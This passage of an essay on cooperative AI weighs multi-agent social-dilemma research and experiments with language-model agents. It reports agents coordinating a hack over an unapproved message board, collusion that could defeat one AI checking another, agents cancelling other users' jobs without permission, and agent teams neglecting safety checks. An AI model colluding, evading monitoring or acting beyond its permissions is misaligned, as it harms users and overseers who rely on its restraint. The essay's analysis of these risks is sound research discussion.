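Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, agrees that alignment isn't enough but has doubts about this response. In 2020 he scored ten research areas on how much they would help prevent AI from causing harm on the scale of human extinction, and called the scores entirely subjective. He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning, the field the games belong to, 2 out of 10. He gave interpretability (making AI systems' decisions understandable to people) and accountability 8 each.

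Critch expected companies to use multi-agent research mainly to deploy fleets of rapidly interacting machines, which might endanger people. He thought the most helpful projects would get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, because this could prevent destructive conflicts between machines. Much of the work on sequential social dilemmas fits this description. But he worried that machines very good at cooperating with each other might leave humans out and eventually replace them.

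Critch was more positive about what researchers learn from the field, which he scored at 6 out of 10. The field lets them see directly how hard it is to make a group of agents behave well, and he thought that most of the extinction-level risk from AI comes from people underestimating this difficulty.

Part of the disagreement is about how companies decide when to release AI systems. Critch argued that research on making AI more robust mostly leads to earlier releases, because companies release a system once it is reliable enough. Critics replied that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, so better methods would also make the released systems more reliable. The same dispute applies to methods for making agents cooperate, and gridworld experiments cannot settle it.

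A more specific reply is that Critch's categories overlap. He gave 7 out of 10 to computational social choice, which studies algorithms for making group decisions from individual preferences. A researcher who designs a voting rule that gets learning agents to share an orchard is working on both computational social choice and multi-agent training. Critch's low score for multi-agent training is therefore a better argument against such training in general than against studying social dilemmas to design better rules.

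Rohin Shah, then a researcher at DeepMind, agreed with the goals of cooperative AI in his Alignment Newsletter. He thought that AI with better cooperative skills would be less prone to conflict and failed bargains. He was most hopeful about AI that helps others to cooperate, because this could also reduce the risk of nuclear war and pandemics. But he called multi-agent reinforcement learning a "plausible but not obvious" way to achieve these goals. He suggested it might be better to train a large language model first and then use human judgments to make it cooperative.

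Developers have since built most AI agents on language models, so Shah's doubt looks well founded. But that doubt concerns the training method, and researchers can also put language models in social dilemmas.

Shah was also more optimistic than Critch that society would find ways to govern AI by default. This may be their most important disagreement, because if courts, contracts and regulators can handle disputes between people with AI agents about as well as disputes between people without them, the argument that alignment isn't enough is much less urgent. Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful agent doesn't automatically make society healthier, and might only speed up a destructive process already under way.

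### When cooperation does the harm

Some evidence supports Critch's worry about machines that cooperate too well. Hammond and colleagues reported that after German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two sellers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) described OpenAI agents that used an unapproved message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. Collusion could also undermine safety methods that rely on AI systems not cooperating, such as having one system check another's work.

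Dafoe and colleagues had discussed these dangers in 2020. People outside a cooperating group can lose out, as consumers do when firms fix prices. The skills needed for cooperation are also useful for coercion, since understanding what others want can reveal their weaknesses, and an agent that can make credible promises can usually make credible threats. Researchers cannot simply leave coercion out, because cooperation often depends on punishment, as it did in the 2018 experiments, where fines kept the apples growing in Harvest.

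They nevertheless hypothesized that large and widely shared increases in cooperative skill tend to make people better off overall, and gave three arguments for this.

One argument is that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is only a "second-order" effect. But second-order effects can be large. A price-fixing cartel typically costs its customers more than it earns its members. The argument also depends heavily on cooperative skill being "widely shared", and even that may not be enough, because a few sellers can organise more easily than thousands of buyers. Dafoe and colleagues accepted that the argument's strength depends on the social context.

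They also argued that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train harder, while gains in cooperative skill add up. This seems right about the balance of power, but it leaves out the cost of competing. After an arms race, both sides can be as strong relative to each other as before, but poorer. Their other example was nuclear deterrence, which they credited with making leaders much less aggressive towards each other. The record of deterrence is encouraging but short, and a single failure could outweigh all the benefits.

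Their historical argument is that larger cooperative structures have tended to prevail over smaller, rivalrous ones, from single cells to animals and from tribes to states. This is the weakest of the three. Larger structures can prevail without making their members better off, and some states grew by conquering their neighbours. Dafoe and colleagues thought that competition between groups had plausibly driven these transitions. The trend also doesn't allay Critch's worry, because a large, efficient network of AI systems that excluded humans would fit the pattern.

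The hypothesis is plausible but mostly untested. A more practical suggestion in the same paper is to look for skills that help cooperation more than coercion. The ability to send messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs may be one, because a listener who is repeatedly misled can start ignoring them. Contracts that bind several parties may be safer than the power to commit alone, which is what someone making a threat needs. Researchers could test both ideas in the grid games if they also measured the effects on players outside the agreement. The ranking in the 2023 Melting Pot contest left those effects out.

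## Do results from these games hold for real AI systems?

Some results from the grid games don't hold even in other simple games, so there is little reason to expect them to carry over unchanged to language-model agents. The basic finding that sensible individual behaviour can leave a group worse off also holds in newer systems, but the explanations and remedies carry over much less well.

### Patience can help or hurt

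In the 2017 experiments, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more. But in 2020, Barfuss, Donges and colleagues found that the same trait can remove a dilemma altogether (*Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*).

The two results are compatible because patient agents favour actions whose benefits come later. In Gathering, tagging a rival takes time now but lets an agent collect apples undisturbed later, so patience encourages aggression. In the model by Barfuss and colleagues, which was designed with climate policy in mind, agents who cooperate give up some reward now to make a later environmental collapse less likely, so patience encourages cooperation.

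*Dynamic Interactions* (Barfuss, 2024) describes a two-player version in which each step is a year. While the environment is healthy, the players get 1 each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 2. These payoffs make a single year a Prisoner's Dilemma. The yearly chance of collapse is 2% if both defect, 1% if one does and zero if neither does. After a collapse, both players get the same bad payoff every year, and recovery takes 10,000 years on average.

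Suppose that bad payoff is −6. Barfuss's formulas then give a different game depending only on how patient the players are:

| Discount factor | Greed | Fear | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | yes | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.98 | no | yes | Stag Hunt |
| 0.995 | no | no | No dilemma: cooperating is always better |

The players can't reciprocate or make agreements here, so only patience can lead them to cooperate, and only if the collapse is bad enough. With a payoff of −3 after the collapse, fear remains however patient the players are. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's research summary, *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), adds that larger groups need a more severe threat to cooperate.

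Making AI agents more far-sighted could therefore increase or reduce cooperation. To predict which, a developer would need to know which choice, cooperating or defecting, gives up reward now for more later.

### Failures with other causes

A group can also do badly in a social dilemma for reasons largely unrelated to the dilemma. Yasir and colleagues found that agents settled for foraging in three versions of the grid Stag Hunt, which they attributed to the complexity of the environment. Neither longer training nor a search over training settings helped.

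Much of the failure seems to come from the difficulty of learning to catch the stag, rather than from distrust between self-interested players. The researchers also trained a single policy to control both agents and maximise their combined reward, which removes any conflict of interest, and it did badly in the same three versions. The amount of randomness doesn't explain the pattern, since agents learned to hunt in a version that randomised both the stag's starting place and its movement, but failed in one that randomised only its movement.

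### More than one way to cooperate

Gathering and Wolfpack each have an obvious cooperative outcome that treats the players alike, but many real negotiations have several cooperative outcomes, and the parties disagree about which is best. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* (Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, 2021) showed that methods that work well in ordinary social dilemmas can fail when the parties disagree in this way.

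Their example is a version of a classic game in which two people want to go to a concert together but have different tastes:

| Choice | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 |
| They choose differently | 0 | 0 |

Two reasonable ideas of cooperation can lead to different choices. A designer who wants the highest total payoff would train an agent to choose Bach, which gives a total of 5 rather than 4, while one who dislikes inequality would train it to choose Stravinsky.

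Stastny and colleagues trained agents for a repeated version of this game, using a method much like the one Clifton had proposed, in which each agent follows a cooperative plan and punishes a partner that departs from it. Two agents trained to maximise their total payoff got about 4 and 1, and two trained for equality got 2 each. When one agent of each kind played together, both got nothing.

Letting the agents negotiate helps, but it creates a new dilemma. Suppose each agent announces which plans it would accept, and the pair picks at random from those acceptable to both. If both agents accept either plan, player 1 averages 3 and player 2 averages 1.5. But if only one agent is that flexible, the other can do better by insisting on its preferred plan. Player 1 can get 4 by insisting on Bach, and player 2 can get 2 by insisting on Stravinsky. If both insist, they get nothing. This has the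 structure of Chicken.

The problem will probably matter in practice, because companies train their agents separately and people disagree about what is fair. Testing agents only with partners from the same training run would hide it.

### From trained agents to language models

An agent in a grid game starts out knowing nothing and learns from a reward the researchers defined. A language-model agent has already learned from an enormous amount of text, and its developer has trained it to follow instructions and behave acceptably. A user then describes the goal in words, which may not capture everything that affects the agent's choices. The agent may also recognise a Prisoner's Dilemma from a textbook.

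This makes it hard to reuse the remedies. For example, a company that rents a finished model can't add inequity aversion because it can't edit the model's training reward. Hammond and colleagues acknowledged in February 2025 that methods for changing agents' incentives had not really transferred to language-model agents.

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli, who helps run the foundation's research and grants, argued that experiments in which current language models play simple games can't provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in the real world. Simple scenarios are easy to score but hard to generalise from, while in complex ones it is difficult to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Language models also react to changes in wording that leave the game unchanged, and they have probably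 seen the classic games in training. They may also behave differently because they recognise a test.

Tilli also worried about false reassurance, because an agent that is bad at pursuing its own goals may look cooperative and become less so as it improves. She proposed studying specific properties of agents, such as whether they keep commitments at a cost, and how each affects what happens in a group.

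### Do similar failures have the same cause?

Hammond and colleagues linked the 2017 games to GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. Language-model agents in GovSim share a resource such as a fishing lake and can discuss how much each should take. Even the best model kept the resource going to the end in fewer than 54% of runs. Newer models can still fail this way. All eight models that Guo, Fang and colleagues tested in 2026 exhausted the orchard in an extended version of Harvest.

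The incentives in GovSim are much like those in Harvest, but agents in Harvest learn to overpick through millions of steps of trial and error, while agents in GovSim read a description and choose. Piatti and colleagues got more sustainable results when they had agents consider what would happen if everybody acted the same way. Doing so didn't change the payoffs, so at least part of the failure came from how the agents thought about the problem.

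*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether language models respond to incentives. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, they may all lose everything they kept. Each player's equal share of the target is 20, but if the risk of loss is below 50%, the group does better on average by contributing nothing.

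Four of the five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, contributed about 20 units at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and the money protected nothing. This looks more like a habit of paying a fair share than a response to the risk. In some models, the habit also weakened easily when the prompt changed. With neutral wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 18 units at zero risk, but only 0.3 when the prompt added that nothing mattered except its own cash.

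Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of the six with Qwen3-235B, which usually stopped contributing in the last round, the groups reached it in only 11 of 30 games. As in Melting Pot, how well agents did with copies of themselves was a poor predictor of how well they did with unfamiliar agents.

AI agents can closely match human behaviour overall while making decisions differently. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared nine open-weight models with people who had played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. With the best-matching model, a version of Llama 4, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among the people. But the model's agents were much more alike than the people were, and they responded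 differently to their neighbours' latest moves.

### Incentives and memory in newer experiments

Work on incentive methods has progressed since Hammond and colleagues wrote about them. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four classic dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers then changed the rules in ways that, according to game theory, should make cooperation possible between selfish players. In the scores below, 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

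| Rule added | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| New partners each round, with detailed records of past play | 0.23 |
| New partners each round, with simpler records | 0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator that can act for those who choose to delegate | 0.70 |
| Binding contracts | 0.80 |

In this study's Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. A contract can change these incentives by making a lone defector give the cooperator 2. If both players sign it, cooperating earns 2 whatever the other player does, and defecting earns 1. The models had to propose the contracts themselves and vote on them.

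Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users switching to whichever models scored best. This reduced cooperation even further in games without an added rule, but raised it to nearly 100% in games with repeated play, mediation or contracts.

This is good evidence that changing the rules can change what language models do. Changing the rules also avoids a weakness of inequity aversion, because nobody has to rewrite another owner's agent. But the experiment assumes that contracts are enforced automatically at no cost and that everyone can see the payoffs. The near-total defection without added rules is also weak evidence of how the models would normally behave, since the researchers had told them to care only about their own points. In three of the four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, eliminating inferior choices step by step leads directly to defection, and the fourth has a similar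 logic.

Comparisons between the two kinds of agent can be misleading, and memory is one example. In the 2017 games, agents with a larger store of past experience defected less. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, mostly found the opposite in language models. They had copies of seven open-weight models play four dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the agents could see. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 92% with two past rounds visible to 21% with 80.

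A grid agent's memory supplies examples for training its network, while a language model rereads its history before each decision, so an old betrayal can keep provoking retaliation. When Liu and colleagues replaced the real history with an equally long, invented record of cooperation, cooperation largely recovered.

Liu and colleagues also trained one small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits. With the longest history, its cooperation rate rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games, although the examples came from only one of those games. They took this as evidence that thinking ahead protects cooperation. But 98% of the examples they drew on ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may partly have just learned to cooperate.

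*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect without any training. A brief reminder to maximise the total payoff across all rounds made several small reasoning models more likely to reciprocate cooperation. This fits the theory of repeated games better than the 2017 result on patience does, but these models were much weaker than the best ones in use.

### Agents doing useful work

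Experiments closer to deployment give agents tools and a practical job. In one setting that Paliskara and colleagues studied, urgent patients contact a fully booked clinic, and for each of them an agent must free a slot by moving a routine appointment, then rebook the displaced patient. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone completed both steps in 84% of cases, compared with 71% when each patient had their own agent and the agents could message each other.

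Selfishness is a poor explanation for this gap. Selfish agents would have grabbed appointments, but when Opus 5's agents failed, they had usually booked their own patient for a later day rather than displace someone. Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents to insist on same-day appointments, act on information from other callers and finish booking before ending a call. These instructions didn't change what the agents stood to gain, but they raised the teams' success rate to 95%, above that of the single agent.

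Agents that shared a computing budget showed behaviour closer to aggression. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission, between about four and seven times per run. This resembles tagging a rival in Gathering, except that runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs without it. Users whose jobs were cancelled might still object, but this apparent defection was not what made the group less productive.

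Agents can also fail together because they run on the same model. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents on the same model reacted to a shared traffic warning in the same way. More than half of the 240 human participants had an average journey of under an hour, but none of the agents did. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a similar problem with nine jobs and two resources. In all 24 trials where agents on one model had a shared record of success, every agent chose the same resource, so the group completed six jobs when it could have completed eight.

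*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that conflicting payoffs are not necessary. All the agents in the teams it studied shared one goal. In one task, a manager and eight coders built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

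The two targets were incompatible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to recommend treatment for at least 27. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the others, the average cost per patient would be at least $1,445. The researchers wanted to know which target the agents would give up.

When agents running Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview built software to catch sepsis cases, the share caught was 59 percentage points lower if a team built it than if a single agent did. The gap was about 5 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a more capable model did not always mean a safer team. In another task, though, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. Treating fewer patients saved money, but the instructions said that a missed case would be fatal.

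Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete system, and they more often ignored the problems they saw, explained them away or treated them as someone else's job. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification combined with a safety lead who had authority to change any part of the code.

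The software team's problem looks a little like Cleanup, where everyone benefits if somebody does a neglected chore. But an agent that cleans in Cleanup gives up apples, while a coder that tests the whole system gives up no private reward. Changing the payoffs is a natural remedy in Cleanup, but the software team needed someone assigned to test the whole system.

Defenders of the games can reply that they model mechanisms rather than forecast behavior. Gathering, for example, can show how scarcity makes aggression advantageous without predicting how often AI agents will fight. The 2017 paper made a fairly modest claim of this kind, limiting its model to cooperation that arises by habit. In her essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tilli also left room for simulations as tests of whether agents with particular properties behave as expected.

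This defence is reasonable, but it implies that a result from a grid game is only a hypothesis about language-model agents. Researchers still have to show that the same mechanism operates in them, and the agents that contributed to preventing a disaster with zero probability show why this can't be assumed. The defence also implies that the games can't be used to determine which group failures matter most. For example, a game designed around conflicting rewards can't measure how much harm comes from agents that share a goal and each leave the safety check to someone else.
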